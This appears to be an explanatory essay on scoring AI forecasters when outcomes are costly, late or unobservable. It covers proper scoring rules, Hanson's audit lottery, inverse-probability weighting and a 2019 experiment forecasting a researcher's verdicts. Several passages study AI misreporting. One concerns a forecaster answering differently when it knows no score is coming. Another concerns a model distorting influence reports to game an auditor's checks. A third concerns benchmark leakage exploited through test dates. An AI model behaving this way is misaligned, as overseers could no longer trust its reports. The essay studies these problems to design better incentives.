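# Scoring AI forecasters on questions that are checked only with small probability

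## Why some forecasts are hard to score

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number. The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait for the outcomes, score each forecast against its outcome, and average the scores over many questions. The scores can also serve as rewards for people in a tournament or for an AI system in training. Both uses require known outcomes. Since 1990, researchers have proposed ways to keep forecasters honest when few or no outcomes arrive. Some proposals settle the true answer to a few randomly chosen questions (a random check) and scale up the rewards. Others compare a forecast with other forecasts.

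AI forecasters have made the problem more pressing, because they will answer almost any question for a few dollars. They are usually general language models, like ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that takes them through a long research process before they give a probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a typical case. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and the blog's author, Scott Alexander, asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing 212 sources. The answer took five minutes and cost $8. Its reasoning was that success would require a remedy against more than 200 viruses, trials and approval in time, and wide use of sprays or air cleaning against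 a mild illness. A system from another company, Preseen, answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster (the psychologist Philip Tetlock's word for someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5–10%, depending on how the question's wording was read.

The three answers agree well, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because two systems that use similar language models and mostly the same web pages can easily make the same mistake.

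### Costly, late and unobtainable answers

The question about colds is hard to score for three separate reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Some forecasts are hard to score because finding the answer is expensive. For example, the United States does not routinely track colds across its whole population, which FutureSearch lists as an obstacle. Large surveys could supply the data if someone paid for them. Many other questions could also be answered with enough money, such as whether a published experiment would give the same result in another laboratory. A sponsor with a hundred such questions may be able to afford answers to only five, so random checks suit this situation.

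Another reason is that some outcomes won't be known for years. Spending more money can't reveal the 2040 rate of colds before 2040, and selecting questions at random for checking doesn't shorten the wait. By then, the score comes too late to train the model that made the forecast or to help anyone deciding today whether to fund the project. Proposals for scoring these forecasts therefore replace the outcome with something available sooner, such as a better-informed forecaster's report or the same forecaster's own later estimate.

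Developers often avoid the wait by backtesting, which means restricting a system to information from before some past date and asking it about events that have happened since. This is fast, but the results are hard to trust. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can use it only because the answer is already "no", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A system with access to the test date can therefore deduce the answer without forecasting. In one widely used set of test questions, at least 3.8% had this flaw. Later information also gets through search engines' date filters. Even a backtest without these problems measures skill only on questions that already have answers, so it does not reward the forecaster for honesty about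 colds in 2040.

The last reason is that there may be no answer to check the forecast against. Pandemic-era behaviour distorts the baseline for 2020–2026, and nobody can go back and count the colds of those years properly, so it might be impossible to verify that colds had fallen by half even if they had. For other questions, the obstacle is one of principle. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, discusses conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, a forecast of what would follow their victory cannot be scored. Even if they win, the result does not settle the causal question that most people have in mind, because a bad economy may have caused both the victory and the crash. Settling it would require comparing what happens if the Democrats win with what happens if they lose, and only one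 of these can be observed.

Random checks cannot help with questions whose outcomes can never be observed. The remaining options are to score forecasts without outcomes or to test forecasters in a setting where events can be replayed. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, is trying the second option with *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Its researchers can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and play on to observe the causal effect directly. They have to assume that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting is about as wide in the game as in the real world.

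### What a proper scoring rule does

Strictly proper scoring rules are a good way to encourage honest forecasts when the outcome becomes known. A scoring rule is a formula that gives a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is strictly proper if reporting the probability the forecaster believes, and no other, maximises its expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier reward, 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it receives 0.91 when the event happens and 0.51 when it does not, so it expects an average reward of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it reports 0.9 instead, the two rewards are 0.99 and 0.19, and the average it expects falls to 0.75. The loss of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the difference between report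 and belief.

This holds in general. For a forecaster who believes p, the expected reward for reporting r is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the event is. The report r affects only the other term, (r − p)², which is zero when r equals the belief p and positive otherwise.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the reward is 1 minus the distance between report and outcome, rather than the squared distance, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1, so the formula rewards exaggeration. The main alternative to the Brier reward is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. It gives ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, so the penalty for assigning probability 0 to the outcome that occurs is infinite.

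A single outcome is not very informative, even under a proper scoring rule. If colds have not halved by 2040, FutureSearch's forecast of 7% will get a Brier reward of 0.9951 and Preseen's 8.8% will get 0.9923. If they have halved, the rewards will be about 0.14 and 0.17. Neither result would show which company had the better forecaster, and it takes a great many resolved questions to distinguish two forecasters this close.

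### Strategic forecasters

A strategic forecaster reports whatever it expects to serve its aims, whether or not it believes the report. A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is its best strategy only if its sole aim is the highest expected score. When it has other aims, whether it reports honestly depends on how large the reward for scoring well is.

Suppose a forecaster benefits from sounding optimistic, gaining b for each unit by which it raises its report, and its Brier reward is multiplied by k. If it believes the probability is p, its best report is p + b/(2k), capped at 1. With b = 0.2 and k = 1, a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of 0.8. Raising k to 10 shrinks the distortion from 0.1 to 0.01. If nobody will ever score the question, k is zero, and the forecaster does best by reporting 1 whatever it believes.

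The other aim may simply be to finish first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark of questions about US politics in 2025, which systems must answer in 2023, when the presidential election looks like a 50/50 bet. A system can pick a winner and make all its other forecasts as if that guess were certain. In the simplest version, where every question depends on the election, honest forecasts of 0.5 get a Brier reward of 0.75 each, while a system that gambles gets either 1 on every question or 0 on every question, for an expected reward of 0.5 per question. Gambling lowers the system's expected score but gives it an even chance of beating every honest competitor, so a prize for first place can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates.

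When a forecaster's score depends only on its own report and on an outcome it cannot influence, a proper scoring rule makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other participants do. Most methods that work without outcomes give a weaker guarantee. Suppose two forecasters with the same evidence both believe 0.7, and each receives 1 minus the squared difference between their reports. If one is honest, the other does best to be honest too, and both receive the maximum of 1. This is a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is each participant's best choice if the others are honest. But both also receive 1 if they answer 0.5 to every question without looking at the evidence. Neither gains by changing alone, since a lone honest report of 0.7 would earn only 0.96, so this is an uninformative equilibrium.

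A forecaster with a dominant strategy doesn't need to trust the others, whereas in an equilibrium it has to expect them to be honest, and the payments in this example give it no more reason to expect honesty than the alternative. Under the same payments, FutureSearch and Preseen would each have earned 0.9997 for their answers about colds, whether or not they were right.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

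The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on questions that do resolve. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments between bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals in the summer round, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate Metaculus Cup in August, before the summer contest had finished. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competitors.

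ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, is a quite different contest but also shows rough parity between superforecasters and the best AI systems. It converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant answer of 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported in October that superforecasters stood at 68.9, the best specialised AI systems at 68.8, ordinary people at 62.8 and language models without special tuning at just over 61. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the statistical adjustment between the two sets of questions "grows less reliable over time".

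This record may not carry over to a question like the one about colds, because the tested horizons are short. Metaculus reports that all 297 scored questions in the spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026, and a typical one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that those resolved by April 2026 were mostly the shortest. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but the dates support its point. Superforecasters first answered the benchmark's questions in July 2024, so none of the ten-year questions from that round can have run for the full ten years.

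Habits that work over three months may also mislead over fifteen years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of assuming that things change more slowly than one thinks, which works well in the short term but perhaps badly in the long term. Metaculus includes this rule in its instructions to its own bots, telling them that "the world changes slowly most of the time". The rule may already fail for AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander counts it among underestimates that recur every year.

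Part of AI forecasters' measured skill comes from information that is unavailable for unusual questions. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and participants see the market price or crowd forecast as it stood ten days before their own forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did worse on these questions than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably did better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50%. Repeating the price would have scored 70.93. The specialised systems at the top may depend on the price less, but a newly invented question has no price. In a test about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, AI systems also did significantly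 worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Even if the skill carried over in full, an AI forecaster might not answer honestly. Astral Codex Ten argues that an AI forecaster is not after anyone's money, so one can simply ask it to answer the intended question in good faith, even though nobody will be able to grade the answer. That may well be true of the systems on sale today, but it is an assumption about their aims, and the tournaments do not test it. Their entrants expect a score on every question, so the results give no evidence of what the same system would report if it could tell that no score was coming.

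## The audit lottery: checking a few questions and scaling the reward

When answers are available but expensive, a sponsor can check a few randomly chosen questions and pay more for forecasts on those. This idea reached forecasting through *Could Gambling Save Science*, in which the economist Robin Hanson (1990) proposed that researchers bet on disputed questions, such as whether continents drift, and that journalists and funders read the odds as current expert opinion. For each question, a bank would sell pairs of coupons at $10 a pair, with one coupon paying $10 if the claim proved true and the other paying $10 if it proved false. If the "true" coupon then traded at $3.20, the price would imply a 32% chance that the claim was true.

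Someone eventually has to decide which coupon pays, and a competent judge may charge more than the market can afford. In Hanson's example, $10 backs the coupons on a question and the judge charges $5, but the rules allow at most 10% of the backing, or $1, to be spent on judging. Hanson's solution is an "audit lottery", which stakes the whole $10 on a gamble that pays $50. If the gamble wins, 10% of the $50 covers the judge's fee and the question is judged, but if it loses, every coupon is worthless and no judge is needed.

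At fair odds the gamble succeeds one time in five. When it does, the correct coupon pays $45 after the fee, for an average of $9 per lottery. A $10 coupon would also have paid $9 after a 10% fee with no lottery. The wrong coupon pays nothing in either case. The lottery therefore adds risk without changing the average value of being right. It works whatever the judge charges, though a $500 charge would require a gamble with a 1-in-500 chance.

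Hanson cites A. Mitchell Polinsky's 1983 textbook *An Introduction to Law and Economics* for the audit lottery, without a page number. He is probably referring to the standard result about fines. If the police catch one offender in twenty, a $2,000 fine deters a $100 harm as well as a $100 fine would if every offender were caught. Hylton and Miceli (2004), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, trace this rule to Jeremy Bentham and warn that it fails in ordinary civil suits, because the right multiplier there depends on how many people decide to sue. A lottery avoids this problem because whoever runs it sets the probability. Rosenberg and Shavell (2005), in *A Simple Proposal to Halve Litigation Costs*, suggested a lottery in which courts would hear a random half of all lawsuits and double the damages.

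### Small tasks and mass claims

The research organisation Ought applied the same arithmetic to small pieces of work, and credits a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano for this framing. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* describes someone with $100 to spend on improving a Wikipedia page, to which volunteers make about 500 edits in a month. The edits range from fixing a character to rewriting whole sections, and assessing each one's value could easily cost more than the edit itself. Ought's baseline solution is to evaluate each edit with probability ε, pay 1/ε times its assessed value if it is drawn, and otherwise pay nothing. With ε at 2%, the payer would examine about ten edits, and an edit worth 20 cents would earn $10 if drawn. Ought concedes that the variance "can be ridiculously high".

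The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz (2021), in *Random Selection for Scaling Standards*, applies the idea on a much larger scale. In his example, a government passes a climate law and sets aside $1 trillion for people who lose disproportionately from it. Millions of people might file claims, too many for any agency to hear carefully. Instead, a tribunal would hear about 1,000 claims drawn at random and divide the entire fund among them in proportion to the losses it found, and all other claims would be worth nothing.

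Few citizens would want to keep a claim this risky, so they would sell their claims to intermediaries before the draw. With ten million claims, each would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of an average payment of $1 billion, and would be worth $100,000 on average before costs. A coal miner's claim would sell for more than a typical restaurant worker's, because the tribunal would probably award it more. Each offer is in effect a forecast of what the tribunal would decide, and competition gives intermediaries a reason to forecast carefully even though the tribunal will examine almost none of the claims. Abramowicz acknowledges that this gives a public responsibility to private firms, which may discriminate and need not give reasons, but he argues that the realistic alternative is often no compensation at all.

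### Why the expected score stays the same

These schemes all rely on inverse-probability weighting, or something close to it: they divide the reward for a checked item by its check probability ε. For a forecast, let z be 1 if the sponsor checks the question and 0 if not. The forecaster receives

(z/ε) · S(r, y),

where S is a strictly proper scoring rule, r is the report and y is the outcome. An unchecked question pays nothing. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this score with the Brier reward as S.

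The proof that it rewards honesty is short. Take a forecaster who believes that the event has probability p, and assume that the draw is independent of the outcome given the report. The expectation of the product then splits into a product of expectations:

E[(z/ε) · S(r, y)] = (1/ε) · E[z] · E[S(r, y)] = (1/ε) · ε · E[S(r, y)] = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The check probability cancels out, so the last expression is the expected score when the sponsor checks every question. Because S is strictly proper, only r = p maximises this score.

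With ε at 2% and a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns 50 × 0.91 = 45.5 if the sponsor checks and the event has happened, 25.5 if the sponsor checks and it has not, and 0 the other 98% of the time. The average reward is 0.79, and reporting 0.9 instead lowers it to 0.75. Both averages are the same as with full checking.

Honesty would be optimal in this example even without the factor of 50. If every question has the same ε, an unscaled score shrinks the expected reward for every report to 2% of its size, so the honest report still scores best. Scaling preserves the strength of the incentive. In the previous section, the forecaster that gained 0.2 per unit of optimism believed 0.7 and reported 0.8 when its Brier reward had full weight. With 2% checks and no scaling, its best report is 1. Scaling is also necessary when ε varies, because a forecaster would otherwise put its effort into the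 questions that the sponsor is most likely to check.

The proof rests on several conditions, and each can fail in practice.

Every question needs a nonzero chance of being checked. If a forecaster knows that nobody can check a question, every report on it earns the same reward, and no multiplier can change that.

Whether a question is checked must be independent of its outcome, given the report. This fails if "yes" answers are easier to confirm, perhaps because events leave public records that non-events don't. If a "yes" is twice as likely as a "no" to be checked, and the sponsor uses the same ε for both, the best report is the share of "yes" answers among checked questions. A forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is 0.7 then reports 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 0.82.

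The check also has to be accurate. If the judge gets one answer in ten wrong in each direction, a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best to report 0.66, the probability that the judge will say "yes". Hanson's remedy is a second market on the same question, with a later or more expensive judge. The first judge has to bet part of the fee that the second will agree with the verdict.

The proof assumes that unchecked forecasters are paid nothing. Any fixed payment would also work, but one that rises with the report would not. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) examines a case of this kind, in which participants report their own competence and those who are not checked receive at least what they claimed. It shows that applying a proper score to only some participants does not make participants truthful in this case.

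Finally, the forecaster must be risk-neutral, caring only about the average payment. People usually aren't, and the consequences depend on how much the payments vary.

### When the report affects the chance of a check

A sponsor may want to check some forecasts more often than others, such as those that would change a decision. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest if the sponsor divides each payment by the probability of checking that forecast. If ε(r) is the check probability for report r, the expected payment is ε(r) × E[S(r, y)]/ε(r), and the probability cancels as before. For example, a sponsor could check 10% of forecasts above 0.9 and 1% of the rest if it multiplied their scores by 10 and 100 respectively.

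Without division by the probability of a check, ε(r), a forecaster maximises ε(r) × E[S(r, y)], and its best report may be far from its belief. Whether that report is too high or too low depends on whether scores are rewards or penalties. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is 0.7, and the sponsor checks in proportion to the report, so that a forecast of 0.8 is twice as likely to be checked as one of 0.4.

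- With the Brier reward, 1 − (r − y)², the expected payment is proportional to r × [0.79 − (r − 0.7)²]. Honesty gives 0.553 and reporting 1 gives 0.70, the maximum. The forecaster inflates its report to attract a check.
- With the Brier penalty, −(r − y)², the expected payment is proportional to −r × [0.21 + (r − 0.7)²]. The maximum is zero, at r = 0. The forecaster reports 0 to avoid a check.

The two formulas differ only by a constant of 1, which makes no difference to honesty when the check probability is fixed.

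*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves similar results for a related problem. A language model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer, and an auditor with a limited budget tests some of these reports by altering the input. The natural policy is to test the parts that the model calls most important. When errors are penalised, this policy rewards the model for reporting real influences as zero, because even an honest report can be penalised when the test is noisy. Adding a bonus for each verified part instead rewards the model for claiming that irrelevant parts had influence.

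Check probabilities that are above zero and don't depend on the reports restore honesty, and applying this to only part of the audit budget comes close. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that always chose its best report reported about 63% of the parts truthfully when audits depended on its reports. This rose to about 98% when the auditor reserved 10% of the budget for tests chosen without regard to the reports. Language models that were shown the payoffs explicitly also became more truthful with the reserve. The theorem about the reserve shows only that honesty beats reporting no influence at all, so the evidence that the reserve prevents subtler distortions comes from the simulations.

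The same problem arises when a sponsor uses forecasts to choose between projects and then sees the result of only the chosen one. Suppose an expert believes that project A has a 0.5 chance of success and project B a 0.05 chance. If the expert is honest, the sponsor picks A, and the expert expects a Brier reward of 0.75. If the expert instead reports 0.04 for A, the sponsor picks B, and the expert expects a reward of 0.95 for predicting B's almost certain failure. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes the general point that an ordinary proper score does not make experts report honestly in this setting.

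The fix is again to randomise. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) discusses a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that a market for such decisions is strictly proper only if the sponsor chooses at random, with a non-zero probability for every option. This is another form of the requirement that ε be above zero, but meeting it costs more, because the sponsor must occasionally carry out a project that everyone expects to fail, whereas a random audit wastes at most the price of a check.

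### How many questions it takes

Random checks give a forecaster the right incentive from the first question. *A Sampling-Based System of Civil Liability* (2014) similarly argues that simple sampling is enough for lawsuits to deter harm, because a potential defendant takes care if it expects to bear the total harm. But finding out which forecaster is better takes far more checks.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out the noise for a benchmark of AI forecasting agents. If an event has probability q, and two forecasters report a and b, the difference between their Brier scores has variance

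4q(1 − q)(a − b)².

If the true probability is 0.7, an honest forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected lead of 0.04 per question over a rival who exaggerates to 0.9. The variance of that lead is 4 × 0.21 × 0.04 = 0.0336. After n checked questions, the standard error of the average lead is √(0.0336/n), and the expected lead equals two standard errors when n = 4 × 0.0336/0.04² = 84. A sponsor who checks 2% of questions therefore needs about 4,200 questions to have 84 checked.

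Even this is optimistic, because with an expected lead of exactly two standard errors, the observed lead will be smaller than that about half the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided 5% test, which requires about 130 checked questions and 6,500 asked. They estimate that smaller differences take far more questions, with about 350 resolved questions needed to show an advantage of 0.02 over market prices and four times as many for an advantage of 0.01. FutureSearch and Preseen gave 7% and 8.8% for colds. If 7% were right for every question in a long series, a sponsor would need to check some 3,200 questions for FutureSearch's expected lead to reach two standard errors, which means asking 160,000 if 2% are checked.

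The figure of 84 already assumes one remedy, scoring rivals on the same checked questions. An event that surprises everyone then lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the comparison. The table shows what happens without this remedy, again for reports of 0.7 and 0.9 and a lead of two standard errors.

| Method of comparison | Questions checked | Questions asked at ε = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, weighted scores averaged over all questions asked | about 3,300 per forecaster | about 166,000 per forecaster |
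| Separate questions, plain scores averaged over checked questions | 420 per forecaster | 21,000 per forecaster |
| Same questions, plain scores averaged over checked questions | 84 | 4,200 |

The first method does badly because a weighted total depends heavily on how many of a forecaster's questions are drawn for checking. When every question has the same ε, averaging over the checked questions removes this noise.

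Subtracting a baseline score makes the payments smaller and less variable. The sponsor pays (z/ε) × [S(r, y) − S(b, y)], where b is a fixed reference such as a constant forecast of 50% or a market price. The forecaster's report does not affect the second term, so the best report is unchanged. With b at 0.5, the honest forecaster's payments of 45.5 and 25.5 become +8 and −12, and the standard deviation per question falls from 5.7 to 1.3. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the score of the market price, so a forecaster who repeats the price earns zero on every question. This would be useful on ForecastBench, where Dominus found that most entries did worse than the price they had seen. The forecaster must be unable to influence the baseline, and someone who can trade in the market can move its price.

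Ought suggests using machine learning to predict the value of tasks that nobody evaluates, and paying the predicted value for them. This greatly reduces the variance, but at ε = 2% almost all the pay comes from the predictor, and Ought expects people to exploit whatever raises the predicted value, such as long comments. A small change to the formula avoids this bias. The payer pays the predicted value f for every task and adds (v − f)/ε for each task it checks, where v is the value that the evaluation finds. The expected payment is then f + (v − f) = v, however bad the prediction is, and a good prediction keeps the corrections small.

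Pooling stakes is the other main remedy. A company that runs one AI system on 4,200 questions pools automatically. With the baseline, the standard deviation of its average payment is about 0.02 per question, compared with 1.3 for someone who answers only one. For people with a single stake, Abramowicz (2025) offers a model in *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications*, which proposes that injured plaintiffs combine their claims voluntarily, through partnerships or trusts, and use random sampling within the group. But if a pool of a hundred forecasters shares equally, each receives only 1% of the benefit of its own honesty, so members' shares have to reflect the quality of their contributions.

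Courts have faced a similar problem when there were too many cases to try. In the asbestos litigation *Cimino v. Raymark*, the court tried 160 of 2,298 cases, sampled at random from each group of plaintiffs, and gave everyone in a group its average verdict. This overpaid some plaintiffs and underpaid others. David Friedman's *More Justice for Less Money* proposes that the plaintiffs' lawyer instead state a figure for each client, and that the defence choose which cases go to trial. The court would then scale every claim by the average ratio of award to claim in the tried cases. Inflating one client's figure would give the defence a reason to choose that case. Because the defence chooses the cases, the scheme depends on its ability to spot exaggeration.

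### Two ways to run a market

A prediction market can treat questions that are not selected for checking in two ways. In a refund market, the operator cancels all trades on them and returns the money. Hanson suggests such bets for questions that may prove too vague to judge. In a forfeit market, such as the audit lottery, shares in those questions become worthless and the winning shares in selected questions pay 1/ε times as much. For ε = 2%, the table shows the results, ignoring judging fees, for a trader who believes the probability of "yes" is 0.7 and spends $100 on "yes" shares at 60 cents each.

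| Result | Probability | Refund market | Forfeit market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question not selected | 98% | $100 | $0 |
| Selected, event happens | 1.4% | $167 | $8,333 |
| Selected, event does not happen | 0.6% | $0 | $0 |
| Expected profit | | $0.33 | $16.67 |

Both designs give a risk-neutral trader a reason to buy below 70 cents and sell above, so in principle both lead to the same price. But the reason is much weaker in the refund market, where a trader with $100 to invest expects to earn only 33 cents from correcting a ten-cent error, which would not pay for an hour of research. Manipulation is also cheap there, because anyone who pushes the price to a false level gets the money back 98% of the time. The forfeit market restores the full expected profit, but the trader will usually lose everything.

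Insurance makes the two designs equivalent. Hanson lets investors in an audit lottery put money into a pot that pays out if their question is not selected. To insure fully, the trader in the table would add $4,900 to the pot, which at fair odds returns $5,000 if the question is not selected. The trader has then committed $5,000 and will get it all back unless the sponsor selects the question, which is the same as making a $5,000 bet in the refund market. The trader therefore has to either bear the risk of the draw or tie up fifty times as much money.

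A platform with many questions can avoid part of this trade-off. If it lists fifty questions and will check exactly one, the same $100 can back a refundable bet on every question, because only one bet can settle. A trader who finds a ten-cent pricing error in each again expects to make $16.67, and has a 70% chance of winning the bet that settles. This seems the better arrangement where possible, although someone else has to pay the judge because refunds raise no money. Hanson's single $10 market needs the lottery because it has no other questions to share the stake.

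### Risk, locked capital and limited liability

Hanson regards risk aversion as the main limit on audit lotteries. Most people would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand dollars than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion, and they won't bet much on a question if a win would exceed their total wealth. Risk aversion also leads forecasters to move their reports towards 50%, because this makes the payments for "yes" and "no" more equal. A forecaster with no other wealth, whose utility is the square root of their money, will report about 0.65 when they believe the probability is 0.7. This effect is negligible when payments are small, but inverse-probability weighting makes the payments on checked questions large.

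A risk-averse forecaster can sell its stake to one of Abramowicz's intermediaries, which hold thousands of claims and can ignore the risk of any single draw. Alternatively, the sponsor can pay in chances of a fixed prize. If a checked forecast earns a Brier reward of 0.91, the sponsor gives the forecaster a 91% chance of $50. Since the only possible payments are $50 and nothing, even a very cautious forecaster does best to maximise its chance of the $50, which it does by forecasting honestly. A 2% chance of a check still motivates a cautious person less than a certain dollar would. An AI system that developers train to maximise average reward should come closer to risk neutrality, but training is slow when the reward is zero on 98% of questions.

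Bets on questions that take decades to settle can lock up traders' capital. Hanson points out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without counting on living to ninety, because they can sell them at any time. He adds that the stakes can be held in shares, which earn the normal return until the question is settled. He concedes that such bets work less well over many decades. News arrives slowly, so traders gain less from being right early, and a manipulator may hold a price at the wrong level, hoping that others can't wait long enough to correct it. Traders may also doubt that the bank holding their stakes will still exist.

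If the sponsor draws the questions to check as soon as forecasting closes, a refund market can return 98% of the money within days, and only the stakes on the selected questions stay locked until 2040. After the draw, however, nobody has a reason to update forecasts on the unselected questions.

Limited liability matters because scaling multiplies losses as well as gains. *Double or Nothing Lawsuits* (Hanson, 1997) imagines someone with a $50 complaint about a noisy party who doubles it or loses it on a coin toss, up to ten times. The complaint would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of growing to $51,200, which the neighbour might not have, and would otherwise become worthless. Hanson replied that plaintiffs would stop doubling before they reached the limit of what they could collect.

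The same difficulty arises with forecasters when a baseline makes some scores negative. If the forecaster from the earlier example cannot pay the loss of 12 units, only the gains count, and it does best to report 1 instead of 0.7. The problem is worse with the logarithmic score, because its penalties have no upper limit even before scaling. A sponsor can avoid the problem by using the plain Brier reward, which is never negative, but the payments are noisier and require a larger budget.

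The alternative is to require deposits. Overcoming Bias' *Lottery Lawsuits, For Small Harm Law* describes a later version of the lawsuit scheme in which both sides to a $100 dispute deposit at least $100, and a single lottery either wipes out both deposits or multiplies both by 1,000. A loser who owes $100,000 then has at least that much in the account to pay it. A forecaster could post a deposit on the same terms. The sponsor can also limit how much it might owe by randomly drawing exactly 84 of 4,200 questions instead of deciding independently whether to check each one. Every question still has a 2% chance of being checked, and with the plain Brier reward the sponsor pays at most 4,200 units in total.

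## Forecasting what a trusted researcher would conclude

Many questions have no official record that settles them, and the best available answer is the judgment of a careful person who has studied the evidence. Lagerros, Goldhaber and Gooen (2019) tried random checks on such questions in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. They asked forecasters to predict what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, would conclude about claims in a history book. She then studied a random subset of the claims.

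### From moderators to researchers

The idea goes back to proposals for running online forums. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, Christiano (2016) suggested "virtual moderation", in which a trusted moderator rules on a limited number of comments and a machine-learning model predicts how the moderator would rule on the rest, mainly from readers' votes. If the moderator usually hides the comments that a certain reader votes down, the model learns to predict that the moderator would hide other comments that reader votes down.

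Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, pointed out that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had described a similar scheme in 2015 that used betting instead of machine learning. Dai proposed combining the two. A model would set the opening odds on each comment, people would bet against it where they saw a mistake, and moderators would review the comments that caused the most disagreement. Christiano replied that he saw no lower limit on the number of reviews, except that the scheme needs some to show forecasters how the moderator thinks and to move money from bad forecasters to good ones.

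An attacker can also exploit the model's reliance on votes. The attacker posts comments that the moderator is sure to hide and has a group of fake accounts vote on them in a fixed pattern. The model learns to predict "hide" from that pattern, and the attacker can then use the pattern against any comment. Buterin's version makes this more expensive, because everyone who posts a comment has to bet that the moderators would approve of it.

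In 2018 Gooen described a general form, "prediction-augmented evaluation". In his example, a respected reviewer scores research papers from 1 to 10. Other people spend a month predicting her scores for 100 papers, and she then reviews ten of them, chosen at random. Because she reviews only ten, she could spend 40 hours on each instead of 4. Gooen expected machine-learning systems to take over the predicting once people had supplied enough examples.

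AI models now do this work in contests that divide money among the software projects Ethereum depends on. *Distilled Human Judgment* describes a 2025 contest in which 50 to 70 jurors compared some of about 4,300 projects. Competing models weighted every project, and those that came closest to the jurors' answers determined how more than $170,000 would be divided.

### The 2019 experiment

Van Nostrand writes "epistemic spot checks", blog posts that test a book by examining some of its claims. For the experiment she chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and added an eleventh about the reliability of the whole book. One of the ten was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than the continent's did. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate. Her estimates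 were usually distributions over the probability she would give the claim after ten more hours of research.

Nineteen forecasters, recruited mainly through effective altruism events and forecasting platforms, predicted the distribution the researcher would give after about 45 minutes of research. They received a base sum plus a payment for beating the group's average forecast, with more money at stake on important claims. They did not know which claims she would study, so they had a reason to work on all of them.

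Van Nostrand then spent six hours on eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. She began with a list of the forecasters' sources and calculations, from which the organisers had removed all probabilities and opinions. After reaching her verdicts, she saw the full forecasts and could revise her answers, but she changed none. To test her consistency, she spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims and re-estimated the others from her notes a week later, and her answers hardly changed.

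Because she checked 80% of the claims, the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when checks are rare and the payments on checked claims are much larger. Even at 80%, the original payment scheme was too harsh, so the organisers doubled the payments after seeing the results. Paying people to beat the group average also discourages them from sharing what they find, although several forecasters wrote detailed comments anyway.

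### Accuracy and cost

The group's average forecast scored about −0.5 on a version of the logarithmic score, compared with about −4 for Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates. As a rough guide, −0.5 is the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens, and −4 is the score for giving it about 5%. (These equivalents imply logarithms to base 2.)

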